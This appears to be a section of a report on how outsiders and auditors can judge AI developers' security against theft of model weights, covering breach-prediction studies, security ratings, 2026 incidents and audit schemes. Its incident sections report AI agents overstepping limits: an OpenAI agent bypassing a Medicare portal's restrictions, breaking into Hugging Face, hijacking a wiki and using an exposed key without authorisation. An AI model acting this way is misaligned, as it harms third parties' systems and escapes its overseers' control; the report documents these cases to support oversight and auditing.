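A large hospital is more likely to report a breach than a small oil company, and a company's size and industry are known without a security scan. *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk* (Hu, Levi and colleagues, 2022) measured how much external ratings add to such basic facts. It studied 38,345 companies in health care, oil and gas, and retail, using Bitsight's ratings and three years of documented breaches. The share of companies with a breach rose from 1.00% in the first year to 1.55% in the third. At those rates, only 8% to 12% of the firms flagged by the invented test above would have a breach.

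They scored each model by how often it would rank a randomly chosen company with a breach above a randomly chosen company without one, a measure known as AUC. Guessing gives 50%. A model using only a company's sector and number of employees reached 76.5%. Adding Bitsight's ratings raised this to 77.8%, and adding information about the company's digital suppliers raised it to 78.8%. The improvement from the ratings was statistically significant, but most of the predictive power came from size and sector. Adding ratings and supplier data did not noticeably improve detection among the companies that the models ranked as most at risk.

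Size and sector may partly predict which organisations disclose breaches, as well as which ones suffer them. American health-care organisations have legal duties to report breaches of patient data, so they appear more often in breach records than companies without such duties. Hu and colleagues mention these duties as a possible reason health care looked so risky, and list inconsistent reporting among the study's limitations.

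*STRisk* (Hammouchi, Nejjari and colleagues, 2024) reports much higher accuracy. It combined technical signals with Twitter data for more than 3,800 American organisations, including likes, retweets and whether the tweets were positive or negative. The best model reached an AUC of 98%, against 86% for technical signals alone.

The design probably inflates these results. To allow for unreported breaches, the researchers changed the labels of 347 organisations from "non-victim" to "victim" because their models classified them as similar to victims. They then trained and tested on the changed labels, so the test partly compared the models' predictions with labels based on earlier model predictions. The Twitter data also ran from January 2016 to September 2019 for every organisation. For an organisation hacked in 2017, it could include two years of tweets written after the attack, some of them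 about the attack.

A separate test on hacks from March 2020 to March 2021 used only earlier data. The model identified 42.85% of the victims with three months of data and 71.42% with six. Those percentages match three sevenths and five sevenths, so the sample may have been as small as seven organisations. The test included only victims, so it can't measure the false-alarm rate, and a model that flagged every organisation would have scored 100%. Social signals may still help predict hacks, but this test is much weaker evidence than the headline figure suggests.

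### Rating companies' claims

The companies that sell security ratings publish their own figures. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (Hanad, Acheli and colleagues, 2026) cites two of them. Bitsight states that companies rated 400 or below, on a scale from 250 to 900, are five times more likely to have a publicly disclosed breach than those rated 700 or above. SecurityScorecard reports that companies rated F are 13.8 times more likely to have a breach than those rated A.

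Both ratios compare only the best- and worst-rated companies, and neither gives the absolute risk. If, hypothetically, 0.5% of A-rated companies had a breach each year, a ratio of 13.8 would mean that about 7% of F-rated companies had one and 93% did not.

Such ratios can be accurate even if ratings improve predictions based on size and sector as little as Hu and colleagues found. Few companies may have the highest or lowest ratings, and low-rated companies may be larger or belong to sectors where breaches are common. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the vendor compared companies of similar size and sector. SecurityScorecard's ratio comes from a report on using machine learning to optimise how well its scores correlate with breaches, so the buyer also needs to know whether the company checked the result against breaches it had not used in the optimisation.

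Vendors also score the same organisation differently. *Cyber Third-Party Risk Management* (Keskin, Caramancion and colleagues, 2021) compared reports from different scoring services and found some similarity, but the scores did "not entirely converge". Hanad and colleagues describe the same findings more strongly, as "substantial disagreement". Some disagreement is expected, because vendors may attribute different servers to a company or weight the same fault differently. But if a customer requires suppliers to score above a threshold, whether a company qualifies may depend on which vendor the customer uses.

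According to Hanad and colleagues, a 2021 review by Woods and Böhme of attempts to quantify cyber risk concluded that visible signals can be useful, but their link to cyber risk is indirect and depends heavily on how the assessor designs the measurement. A score can therefore measure visible faults consistently and still be a poor measure of the chance or cost of a breach.

### When some checks do not apply

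In their own experiment, published in July 2026, Hanad and colleagues predicted security ratings rather than breaches. A company may want to know how much a particular repair would raise its score, but a rating service that answered every such question exactly would gradually reveal its secret formula. The researchers therefore trained a model to imitate one commercial service's email security scores, which range from 0 to 100. They used 5,188 distinct configurations and 40 possible checks.

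Many checks apply only to some organisations. A company that does not sign its mail, for example, has no signature to examine. The imitation's average error was 0.78 points when its inputs showed which checks applied and 1.46 points when they included only the checks' results. The researchers then hid some of the checks, starting with those that applied least often, and recorded how the predictions changed.

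| Checks kept | Predictions that moved by more than 2 points | Average change in predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.27% | −0.1 |
| 18 | 69.38% | +4.5 |
| 14 | 83.50% | +8.1 |
| 10 | 97.43% | +20.2 |

Reducing the number of checks from 22 to 18 made most predictions unstable. With fewer checks, the model imitating the rating service also predicted better scores on average, although nothing about the organisations had changed. Hanad and colleagues warn that this result describes their model and not the rating service's formula, so it does not show that commercial ratings are inflated for companies with little to examine. They did find that configurations with low scores tended to have fewer applicable checks and were harder to predict, even before they hid any checks from the model.

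Predictions can therefore be more reliable for some organisations than for others, which an average error would hide. The researchers trained a second model to identify and reject unstable cases. When they allowed at most 15% of the accepted predictions to be unstable, it accepted only 16% of cases. With a 30% limit, it accepted 89%. An assessor could similarly state how many checks each score is based on and give no score when there are too few.

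### Would the results hold for AI developers?

There are too few leading AI developers to repeat these studies on them. The Future of Life Institute's index, for example, covered nine companies. At the invented breach rate of 2% a year, nine companies would have one breach about every five and a half years, so a researcher would wait decades to find out whether the low-rated ones were breached more often. Even at ten times that rate, they would have fewer than two breaches a year. Any forecast for an AI developer therefore has to use error rates measured on other kinds of organisation.

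Those organisations mostly faced other kinds of attack. In the largest of the three incident databases that Liu and colleagues used, 368 of the relevant incidents were attacks on web applications and only 16 were espionage. They excluded deliberate misuse by insiders and theft of equipment. They also state that their method is not aimed at highly targeted attacks with geopolitical motives, and that it comes closer to estimating whether an organisation would fall victim if somebody targeted it. A foreign intelligence service that wants a particular developer's model weights will still pursue them if the developer manages its certificates well, perhaps by bribing an employee or going through a supplier.

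Theft of model weights may also never appear in the data. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice. Even ordinary breaches take a long time to discover, and Hammouchi and colleagues cite an average of up to 206 days. A theft that the developer does discover may still stay secret, as RAND's interviewees said most well-resourced state attacks do. A study that relies on public reports would count a developer with an undiscovered theft as one whose security had succeeded.

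Good security can make a company look worse in data on reported breaches, because better monitoring may detect more attacks. Hammouchi and colleagues cite research by Sen and Borle in which investment in IT security was associated with a higher risk of a data breach. This may also have happened for other reasons, such as companies spending more because attackers already target them. But if detection is part of the reason, a model trained on reported breaches will partly predict which companies find and disclose their failures.

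To test whether missing reports would harm their program, Liu and colleagues relabelled some known victims as non-victims during training, and found no difference. This offers limited reassurance, because so few of the relabelled victims ended up in the training sample that they could hardly have affected the program. The victims were also chosen at random, but an AI developer's undisclosed breaches are unlikely to be a random selection, since the most skilled attackers are the hardest to detect.

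Size and sector are poor guides to the value of an AI developer's secrets, too. The simplest model that Hu and colleagues tested rated most companies with few employees as safe, but an AI developer with a few hundred staff may hold weights that cost more than $100 million to train. Supplier data could help. When the researchers added it, the ten companies whose risk rank rose most each had 100 employees or fewer, and most had unusually many connections to suppliers. AI developers also depend on cloud providers and contractors, but nobody has shown that these measurements predict theft from AI developers.

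### External signals as a sign of general care

Even with these limits, visible faults may reveal how carefully an organisation manages security in general, as Edwards and colleagues argue. An expired certificate is unlikely to let a botnet in, but a company that forgets to renew certificates may also be slow to find infected computers. They call the common cause of both problems "security immaturity". If they are right, an AI developer that neglects its public servers may also be careless with internal ones, including those that hold copies of its weights.

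The forecasts by Liu and colleagues gave about twice as much weight to how long a network's blacklist numbers stayed high or low, and how often they changed, as to how high the numbers were. The researchers interpret this as a sign that response time matters. The small improvement from ratings in the study by Hu and colleagues suggests that outside signals carry some information about a company's security beyond its size and sector.

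But the botnet data support the argument only weakly. File sharing, the strongest signal, can lead directly to infection because many shared files contain malicious software. Edwards and colleagues accept that some of the infections may have come from these files. The faults that could plausibly be linked to infection only through general carelessness, such as bad certificates, had correlations below 0.18. A company with many such faults is somewhat more likely to have other problems, but there will be many exceptions.

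Organisations with few externally visible faults can also suffer serious breaches. Hammouchi and colleagues describe 86 organisations labelled as victims that their model misclassified when it had only technical signals. These organisations had almost no visible faults apart from some open ports.

None of these studies compared external signals with the internal controls that protect an organisation's most valuable files. Edwards and colleagues suggest that password policies, staff training and internal access rules probably also reflect maturity, but leave measuring them to future work. At an AI developer, one team may run the public website while another guards the weights on a separate network, with its own budget and rules. Serious faults that go unfixed for months are a good reason to doubt the company's routine maintenance and to ask for internal records. A clean scan, or the A that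 Cybernews gave to half of the model providers it graded, gives some reassurance about opportunistic attackers but very little about insiders or states.

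## What stays unknown after external observation?

RAND's lists of measures for its five security levels name the controls a well-defended developer would have, so readers can also use them to count how many of those controls an outsider misses.

### Eight areas of control

The table takes eight areas from RAND's lists. An inference here is a conclusion that rests on an assumption the outsider cannot check.

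| Area | What an outsider can see | What an outsider can only infer | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and copies of weights | Published commitments; models offered for download | Which cloud companies probably hold copies | The number of copies, their locations and any forgotten ones |
| Access approval | Policy statements; staff keys leaked in public code | How carefully staff handle their logins | Who can read the weights; copies made without approval |
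| Network separation | Servers that answer from the internet | Whether an exposed internal tool points to wider faults | Routes between internal networks; limits on data leaving the weight store |
| Monitoring | A reporting address; the company's reaction to warnings | Speed of detection, from the dates of known incidents | What the logs record, who reads the alerts, and attacks nobody noticed |
| Staff vetting and insider threat | Job advertisements and published staff policies | Roughly how many people might need access | Background checks, individual permissions and internal investigations |
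| Physical sites | Known offices, fences and guards | Which data centres the company uses | Locked inner rooms, visitor logs and searches for hidden devices |
| Suppliers and cloud hosts | Named partners; domain records that point to a host | Which suppliers matter most | Suppliers' own controls, and which of their staff have access |
| Response to incidents | Public notices and their dates | Whether the company has a working procedure | Rehearsals, undisclosed incidents and decisions not to report |

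At SL2 and above, RAND recommends that developers keep every copy of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on this. If a company offers its model through two cloud providers, an outsider can reasonably guess that both hold a copy. But the outsider would have no similar evidence of a copy that a researcher made for an experiment and forgot to delete.

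The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number was cut to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. An outsider who agreed with the stricter experts still couldn't check whether a company meets their limit, because the number of people with access is in the company's permission records.

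A scan finds machines that are reachable from the internet, but not the routes from those machines to the rest of the company's network. Outsiders sometimes learn about internal barriers when one fails. OpenAI published an account of one such failure at Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking skills. On 29 July 2026, Irregular told OpenAI that a configuration mistake had given the models under test internet access, although they had been told in their instructions that they had none. A scan of OpenAI's website could not have found this mistake.

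RAND's monitoring measures for SL3 include automatic alerts for unusual activity, staff who watch sensitive operations, and frequent searches for signs that an attacker is already inside. Outsiders learn about such monitoring mainly when it fails. For example, iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI took a week to notice that its agent had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Outsiders rarely hear about the attacks that monitoring stopped, so they cannot tell how often it succeeds.

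Staff controls are even harder to observe. RAND's SL2 list does not cover insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 adds a programme against insider threats, and SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity and vetting of investors. A company would spoil an integrity test by announcing it in advance. Physical security is partly visible. A passer-by may see the guard at a data centre's gate, but nobody outside can tell whether staff searched the building for unauthorised devices last week.

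An outsider assessing a developer's suppliers has to judge two companies' controls. At SL3 and above, RAND expects the security of a developer's supply chain to match the developer's own. Publicly available domain records often identify a cloud host, but an assessor would need the developer's permission lists, and probably the supplier's staff records, to learn which contractors can reach an important system.

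Developers may also become harder to assess as their security improves. RAND's SL4 list includes designating sensitive details of the weight security system, which presumably means that fewer people learn them. A developer that follows this advice will publish less about its best controls than one that doesn't.

### Why the evidence is missing

Evidence can be missing because a control leaves no trace visible from outside, because nobody can link a trace to the company or to an important system, or because a failure went undetected or undisclosed. More scanning helps with only one of these causes, so they need separate treatment.

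Background checks, locked rooms, approval rules for copying model weights and most internal monitoring leave no trace outside the developer, so an external scan provides no evidence for or against them. An assessor has to ask the developer for records of these controls and should mark them "unknown" until the records arrive, because neither a low nor a high score would be justified.

Sometimes a trace exists, but an outsider cannot connect it with the company. The breach at LastPass, which makes a password manager, is an extreme example. RAND reports that the attack began with outdated media software on an employee's personal computer, more than two years after a fix for the flaw had come out. Someone scanning LastPass's own domains would have had no reason to look at that computer.

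In other cases it is clear who owns a system but not how important it is, as with the private models that Wiz could access through a leaked token. Better attribution and a little cooperation can both help. A developer could confirm which assets it owns and which of them connect to anything important, without letting the assessor into its network.

A direct question, a contract or a law may bring out an incident that a company has kept quiet, but if the company never noticed a breach, its staff can deny it in good faith. RAND's figures on zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, show how long this ignorance can last. A collection kept by Google's researchers records an average of 30 a year since 2014 that attackers were using before the flaws were officially discovered. RAND treats this as a minimum, because some attacks escape detection. It also cites research on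 flaws found by people who develop attack tools, in which the median time before an outside party found the same flaw was five years.

### What silence about breaches means

A breach becomes public only if someone discovers it and someone then discloses it. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how likely each step is, which varies with the kind of breach. In the invented example below, a state steals model weights from 20 of 100 developers, and criminals steal customer data from 20 of another 100. The data thefts are easier to detect, perhaps because the criminals offer the data for sale, and the law requires companies to report them.

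| | Weights stolen by a state | Customer data stolen by criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with a theft | 20 | 20 |
| Thefts the developers discover | 10 | 18 |
| Thefts that become public | 3 | 16 |
| Developers with no reported theft | 97 | 84 |
| Thefts among developers with no reported theft | 17 (18%) | 4 (5%) |

As an illustration, a clean record might lower the estimated chance of a customer-data theft from 20% to 5%, and that of a state stealing weights only from 20% to 18%. The real rates are unknown, but a clean record is probably weaker evidence against theft by a state, because most state attacks appear to be kept secret.

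Publicly known leaks of AI models also tend to be easy to notice. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cites news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Meta's model appeared online, where anyone could find it, whereas an intelligence service that stole a model would have strong reasons to keep its copy private.

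Disclosure laws let outsiders infer more from a developer's silence, but only to a degree. According to Fortune (2026), no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose the incidents in which its agents acted without authorisation. The European Union's AI Act gives providers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident and two days for the most severe ones, but those reports go to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. In September 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report about a German wiki that the company's agents had hijacked. It would not tell journalists when the report had arrived, so outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had met the deadline.

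Even a legal duty to report breaches does not guarantee prompt reports. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an official audit of Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agency notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches between the financial years 2018–19 and 2024–25. In 117 cases (71%), it did so 50 or more days after learning of the breach. This is one government agency, and AI developers may do better or worse.

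Breach totals are also ambiguous. The audit by Australia's national auditor, ANAO, quotes the country's privacy commissioner as saying that businesses and government reported 1,113 data breaches in 2024, up from 893 the year before. The commissioner expected the threat to persist, but part of the rise may reflect better detection and reporting.

Because developers can take months to disclose incidents, the last few months of a clean record deserve the least weight. In September 2026 OpenAI published six cases of unexpected behaviour by its models, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. It had discovered some of them on 25 May, more than three months earlier. In one, a model found an exposed key and used it without authorisation. OpenAI had previously waited to collect several cases before publishing, but it now promises to release reports sooner, even if it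 hasn't fully corrected the behaviour. If it keeps that promise, a month without reports will be stronger evidence than before that it found no incidents. A company that regularly publishes small incidents may also deserve more trust than one that has never published any, because its staff evidently look for failures and admit them.

### Three failures in 2026

Until late March 2026, anyone who knew how to query the system behind Anthropic's website could retrieve unpublished files from it. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the system held close to 3,000 items that had not appeared on the company's public news or research pages. Many were discarded images and banners, but others described a private event for chief executives and an unreleased model, later announced as Mythos. The system made files public unless somebody marked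 them private, and staff had apparently forgotten to do so.

The evidence was on the open internet before anyone reported it, and it was easy to connect with Anthropic. A passive assessment could have found it. The French study of maritime companies, for example, looked for storage that listed its contents. Instead, according to Quartz, the Fortune journalist Nolan identified the exposed data, and two security researchers assessed it at the magazine's request. Fortune told Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, Anthropic closed the access, and Fortune published its story the same evening. Nolan did not report when the files first became reachable, so the full length of the exposure is unknown.

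Anthropic blamed human error and said that the material did not involve its core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data or security architecture. Outsiders could check part of this by reading the files, but they could not check whether the store was connected to more important systems. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) describes another mistake days later. Two such lapses within a week are some evidence of careless publishing, but much weaker evidence about how well the company protects model weights.

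In April the problem lay with a supplier. A small group from a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the same day that Anthropic announced it would let a limited number of companies test the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Fortune (2026), the group also used knowledge of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from Mercor, a start-up that helps train AI models.

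Before the access became publicly known, an outsider could see that Anthropic planned a restricted release and might have guessed that suppliers would be involved, but could not see the contractor's permissions. The information leaked from Mercor was a clue of sorts, but few people could have known that it would help someone access a model that Anthropic had not yet announced.

Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, about two weeks after it began. The Next Web reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which makes the claim of access hard to dismiss. Anthropic responded that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorised access" through a supplier's environment. That wording does not show whether its own monitoring had detected anything before journalists contacted it. Two days later Fortune, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access.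 Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic had no evidence of an impact on its core systems, and none of these accounts describes a theft of the weights. The group's use of the model shows a serious failure of access control, but theft of the weights would be a greater loss.

The June case involved OpenAI's control over its own AI agent. In an internal evaluation, OpenAI had asked an unreleased agent to research medical spending. When an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics refused some of its requests, the agent got round the restrictions and reached non-public files. The agent lacked the safeguards OpenAI usually puts on its public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Australia's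 deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Before the intrusion, an outside assessor of OpenAI had nothing to find, because the agent was internal and the test was private. Any trace of the intrusion would have been on the Australian government's systems, which failed to detect it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, which is how it discovered the intrusion.

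Government documents described by Information Age make it possible to divide up the delay, using Australian dates:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| From the intrusion to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's announcement | 10 to 24 September | 14 days |

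In the first stage, OpenAI failed to detect the intrusion, so asking it about incidents in July would probably have produced an honest but wrong answer. In the second stage, it failed to disclose the intrusion. The Australian government was mostly responsible for the last two weeks. OpenAI had written to an address for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of it. The public record contained no sign of the intrusion throughout the 97 days.

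A count of OpenAI's known incidents made today will probably turn out too low, because the company is still reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and will take months. The Standard's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and supported mandatory reporting of breaches. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes him as saying that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

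### When the exterior misleads

A company can appear secure from outside and still have weak access control. In the Mythos case, even a perfect scan of Anthropic's own servers would not have shown what one contractor's employee could access. Strong general security practices do not rule out a breach either. RAND mentions that attackers infected the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a security company, with spyware that used four zero-days, and treats the case as proof that such flaws exist even at companies that strongly prioritise security.

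The opposite error, treating a visible fault as evidence of weak internal security, is also common. When RAND wrote its report in 2024, automated scans found known weaknesses or other security issues on about 40% of websites. Faults this common do little to distinguish careless organisations from careful ones. The exposed Anthropic store was a more serious fault than most, but if the company's description is right, it was far removed from the model weights. The March exposure came from a setting on a publishing system and the April one from a supplier's environment, and the reports do not link them. The April exposure therefore does not show that an assessor would have been right to cut Anthropic's rating for weight security because of the March one.

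An external scan can misreport some defences as faults. RAND's SL3 list includes honeypots, decoy systems that attract intruders so that staff notice them. If a honeypot is reachable from the internet, the scan may record it as a carelessly exposed server. A scan also cannot show how many layers of defence are behind an exposed system. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so the same hole in the outermost layer could be minor at one company and disastrous at another.

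How much a fault matters depends partly on how close it is to the assets the assessor wants to protect. If those assets are model weights, an expired certificate on a jobs page is far from them, while a leaked key to a store of private models is very close. A publicly readable file store should concern a customer worried about uploaded files more than an investor worried about stolen weights, because the same mistake could expose the customer's files next time.

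False alarms are easier to correct than false reassurance. An assessor who sees a fault will ask what the faulty system connects to, and the developer can often answer within a day. If no faults are visible from outside, nothing prompts the assessor to ask further, so a loose approval rule or a contractor's excessive permissions can go unexamined until somebody misuses them.

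## What can an authorised internal audit establish?

An authorised audit can find the loose approval rules and excessive permissions that outside observation misses. Suppose a developer claims that nobody can copy a full set of its model weights without approval from two people, and a large customer asks for an independent check.

### From a claim to a finding

The auditor begins by turning the claim into criteria, the requirements that the evidence has to meet. The claim leaves open whether nightly backups count as copies, whether the requester can be one of the two approvers, and whether approval must come before the copy. The auditor and the developer settle these points in writing and agree on the scope, which is the models, sites and months the audit will cover. In this example, two people other than the requester must approve each full copy beforehand, at every site, from January to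 June.

A narrow scope can make an accurate report misleading. In the opinion article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads an audit firm that sells AI assessments, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". An auditor might check the storage of a developer's best-known model but miss an experimental one, or a customised version whose weights are stored in a customer's data centre. The public product's login system might also be excellent while the servers that hold the weights are poorly protected.

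The auditor then needs a complete list of the systems that hold weights. The developer supplies one, and the auditor compares it with other records, such as cloud bills and inventories of storage hardware. A large block of storage that appears on a bill but not on the list needs an explanation. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware partly because a company that cannot account for its computing use may not fully understand its activities, or may be misleading the auditor.

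Interviews show how staff do the work in practice. An engineer might mention that during outages the on-call team copies weights through an emergency account and collects the approvals the next morning. An auditor who read only the written policy would not know to look for this.

Next, the auditor checks whether the settings allow anyone to bypass the approval step. The auditor should watch an employee open the live configuration, because a screenshot may come from a test system with stricter settings. The configuration can also change after the inspection, so the auditor needs a record of changes for the whole six months.

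The auditor checks whether staff followed the rule by comparing a sample of records with the criteria. Any record that fails is an exception. If three copies received their second approval the morning after they were made, the auditor reports three exceptions, even if an outage explains all of them. The explanation affects how serious they are. Before the report is final, the developer can correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues support this step, provided it does not give the developer undue influence over the conclusions.

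### What 60 clean records establish

Suppose the developer approved 10,000 requests for access to its weights in a year. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds that all of them followed the rule. If a proportion *p* of all the approvals had broken it, the chance of drawing 60 clean records would be about (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

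With 95% confidence, then, no more than about 4.9% of the 10,000 approvals, or about 490, broke the rule. The sample is not evidence that 490 violations occurred, but it cannot rule them out. The auditor would need 299 clean records to lower the bound to 1%, and about 100 violations would still be possible. A single violation among the 60 would raise the bound to about 7.7%.

This precision may be enough to show that staff generally follow a routine. It gives much less assurance against theft, because an attacker may need only one improper approval. If exactly one of the 10,000 approvals was fraudulent, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. When the records are in a consistent electronic form, the auditor can write a program to check all 10,000 instead of a sample.

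Neither method helps if the list is incomplete. An employee who copies the weights through an administrator account never asks for approval, so the approval system has no record of the copy. The auditor could check every approval on the list and find nothing wrong. It is better to start from the storage log and look for an approval to match each entry, provided nobody can delete entries from the log.

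The selection also has to be random. If the developer chooses the 60 records, the formula no longer applies, because staff could pick records without problems.

### SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates

Many technology companies already pay for standard examinations of their security. SOC 2 is an examination by an independent accounting firm under the rules of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company describes a system and the controls that protect it, and the auditor judges them against the institute's criteria. The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certification body checks whether a company meets it.

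| Document | What the auditor or certification body attests | Period |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The company described its system fairly, and the design of its controls was suitable | One date |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The same, and the controls operated effectively | Several months, often up to a year |
| ISO 27001 certificate | The company has a working process for identifying security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them | Usually three years, with yearly check-ups |

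A Type 1 report therefore covers design effectiveness but not operating effectiveness. If staff stopped following the two-approval rule a week after the auditor's chosen date, the report would still be accurate. A Type 2 report is much stronger evidence, and it includes the auditor's tests and the exceptions they found. An ISO 27001 certificate concerns the management process, so it doesn't show how often any particular control failed. The Cybernews ranking of 500 companies gave credit for a certificate under either scheme, which hides these differences.

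None of these documents shows that a state attacker would fail to steal the weights. Unlike RAND's Security Levels, SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't specify which attackers a company should be able to withstand. The company decides, within broad requirements, which risks to reduce and which to accept. For example, it might meet an access-control requirement by having one manager approve each request. The auditor checks that the manager approved the requests but does not try to bribe the manager or break into the manager's laptop.

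A SOC 2 report may not cover the model weights. A developer could obtain one for the product that business customers use and leave out the research computers where it trains models. It could also exclude its cloud provider's controls, in which case the reader needs the provider's report too. A clean Type 2 report is useful to a customer worried about uploaded files, if the system that stores those files is in scope. If the concern is a state stealing the weights, the report shows at most that the developer carries out some basic controls consistently.

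Auditors are starting to adapt these schemes to AI. Desai reports that the AICPA and the company AIUC now offer SOC 2 examinations together with a certification called AIUC-1, which includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. This should help customers who worry about what an agent might do with their data, but the agent tests don't assess how the developer stores its weights.

### Degrees of assurance

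Auditors distinguish limited from reasonable assurance. To give limited assurance, they mostly ask questions, read documents and look for signs that something is wrong. Reasonable assurance, which a SOC 2 auditor aims for, requires enough evidence to support a positive conclusion, though some risk of error remains.

The degree of assurance describes how confident the auditor is, not how good the security is. As Brundage and colleagues point out, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. For someone worried about state attackers, limited assurance that a developer met demanding criteria is more useful than reasonable assurance that it met modest ones.

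Who employs the auditor also matters. A company's own auditors are employees who check the work of other departments and ideally report to the board. They can look at systems all year, they know where problems usually occur, and they need no special arrangements to read secret material. But the company sets their pay and budget, and outsiders rarely see their reports. An outside auditor has more freedom to criticise, but less time and less knowledge of the systems.

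Large companies use both internal and outside auditors, and the outside auditor can save time by rechecking part of the internal audit department's work instead of starting again. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal safety processes, not a replacement.

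### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues adapted these ideas to AI developers in January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels differ in what the auditor can see, how much the auditor takes on trust and whether the audit could detect deliberate deception.

| Level | Length and access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasibility, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Most company statements; any intentional concealment would go undetected | Achievable already |
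| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, incident records, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
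| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little; the auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and the dates they give depend on significant investment starting soon.

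AAL-1 is a poor guide to the protection of model weights because it concentrates on one AI system and relies heavily on the company's written statements. AAL-2 is the first level whose list of detectable problems includes basic failures of security controls. Auditors will not have directly verified every important part of the company's information security procedures until AAL-3.

In the two-approval example, an AAL-1 auditor might read the policy and accept a manager's signed statement that staff follow it. An AAL-2 auditor would check a sample of the logs and interview the engineers, and would probably discover the emergency account. But a developer that hid a second store of weights could still pass this audit. An AAL-3 auditor could look anywhere and would have a full account of computing use, which would give them a good chance of finding the hidden store. AAL-4 adds measures to deal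 with a developer that falsifies its records, including destructive tests of hardware samples and rewards for whistleblowers who report theft or undeclared computing.

AAL ratings and Security Levels measure different things. AAL-4 concerns whether the company could fool its auditors, while SL4 concerns whether a capable state institution could steal the weights. So an AAL-4 audit might establish beyond serious doubt that a developer has reached only SL2.

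The estimated costs are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Brundage and colleagues consider these figures very uncertain. Even so, an AAL-2 audit would probably cost little compared with training a leading model. Scarce expertise and the developer's reluctance to share secrets are likely to be larger obstacles than the fee.

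### What developers have agreed to

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of leading AI models had only the access that any customer could buy. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments concentrated on what models could do and seldom examined how companies managed risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues counted this review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had also tested each other's systems.

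The Frontier Model Forum's account of its members' practices shows the same emphasis. Outside assessors may repeat a developer's tests, review its methods, or run their own tests. The examples mostly concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and the safeguards against them. The report does not cover broader auditing or compliance checks. It also acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test. Similarly, reviewing the design of a control cannot show whether it works in operation.

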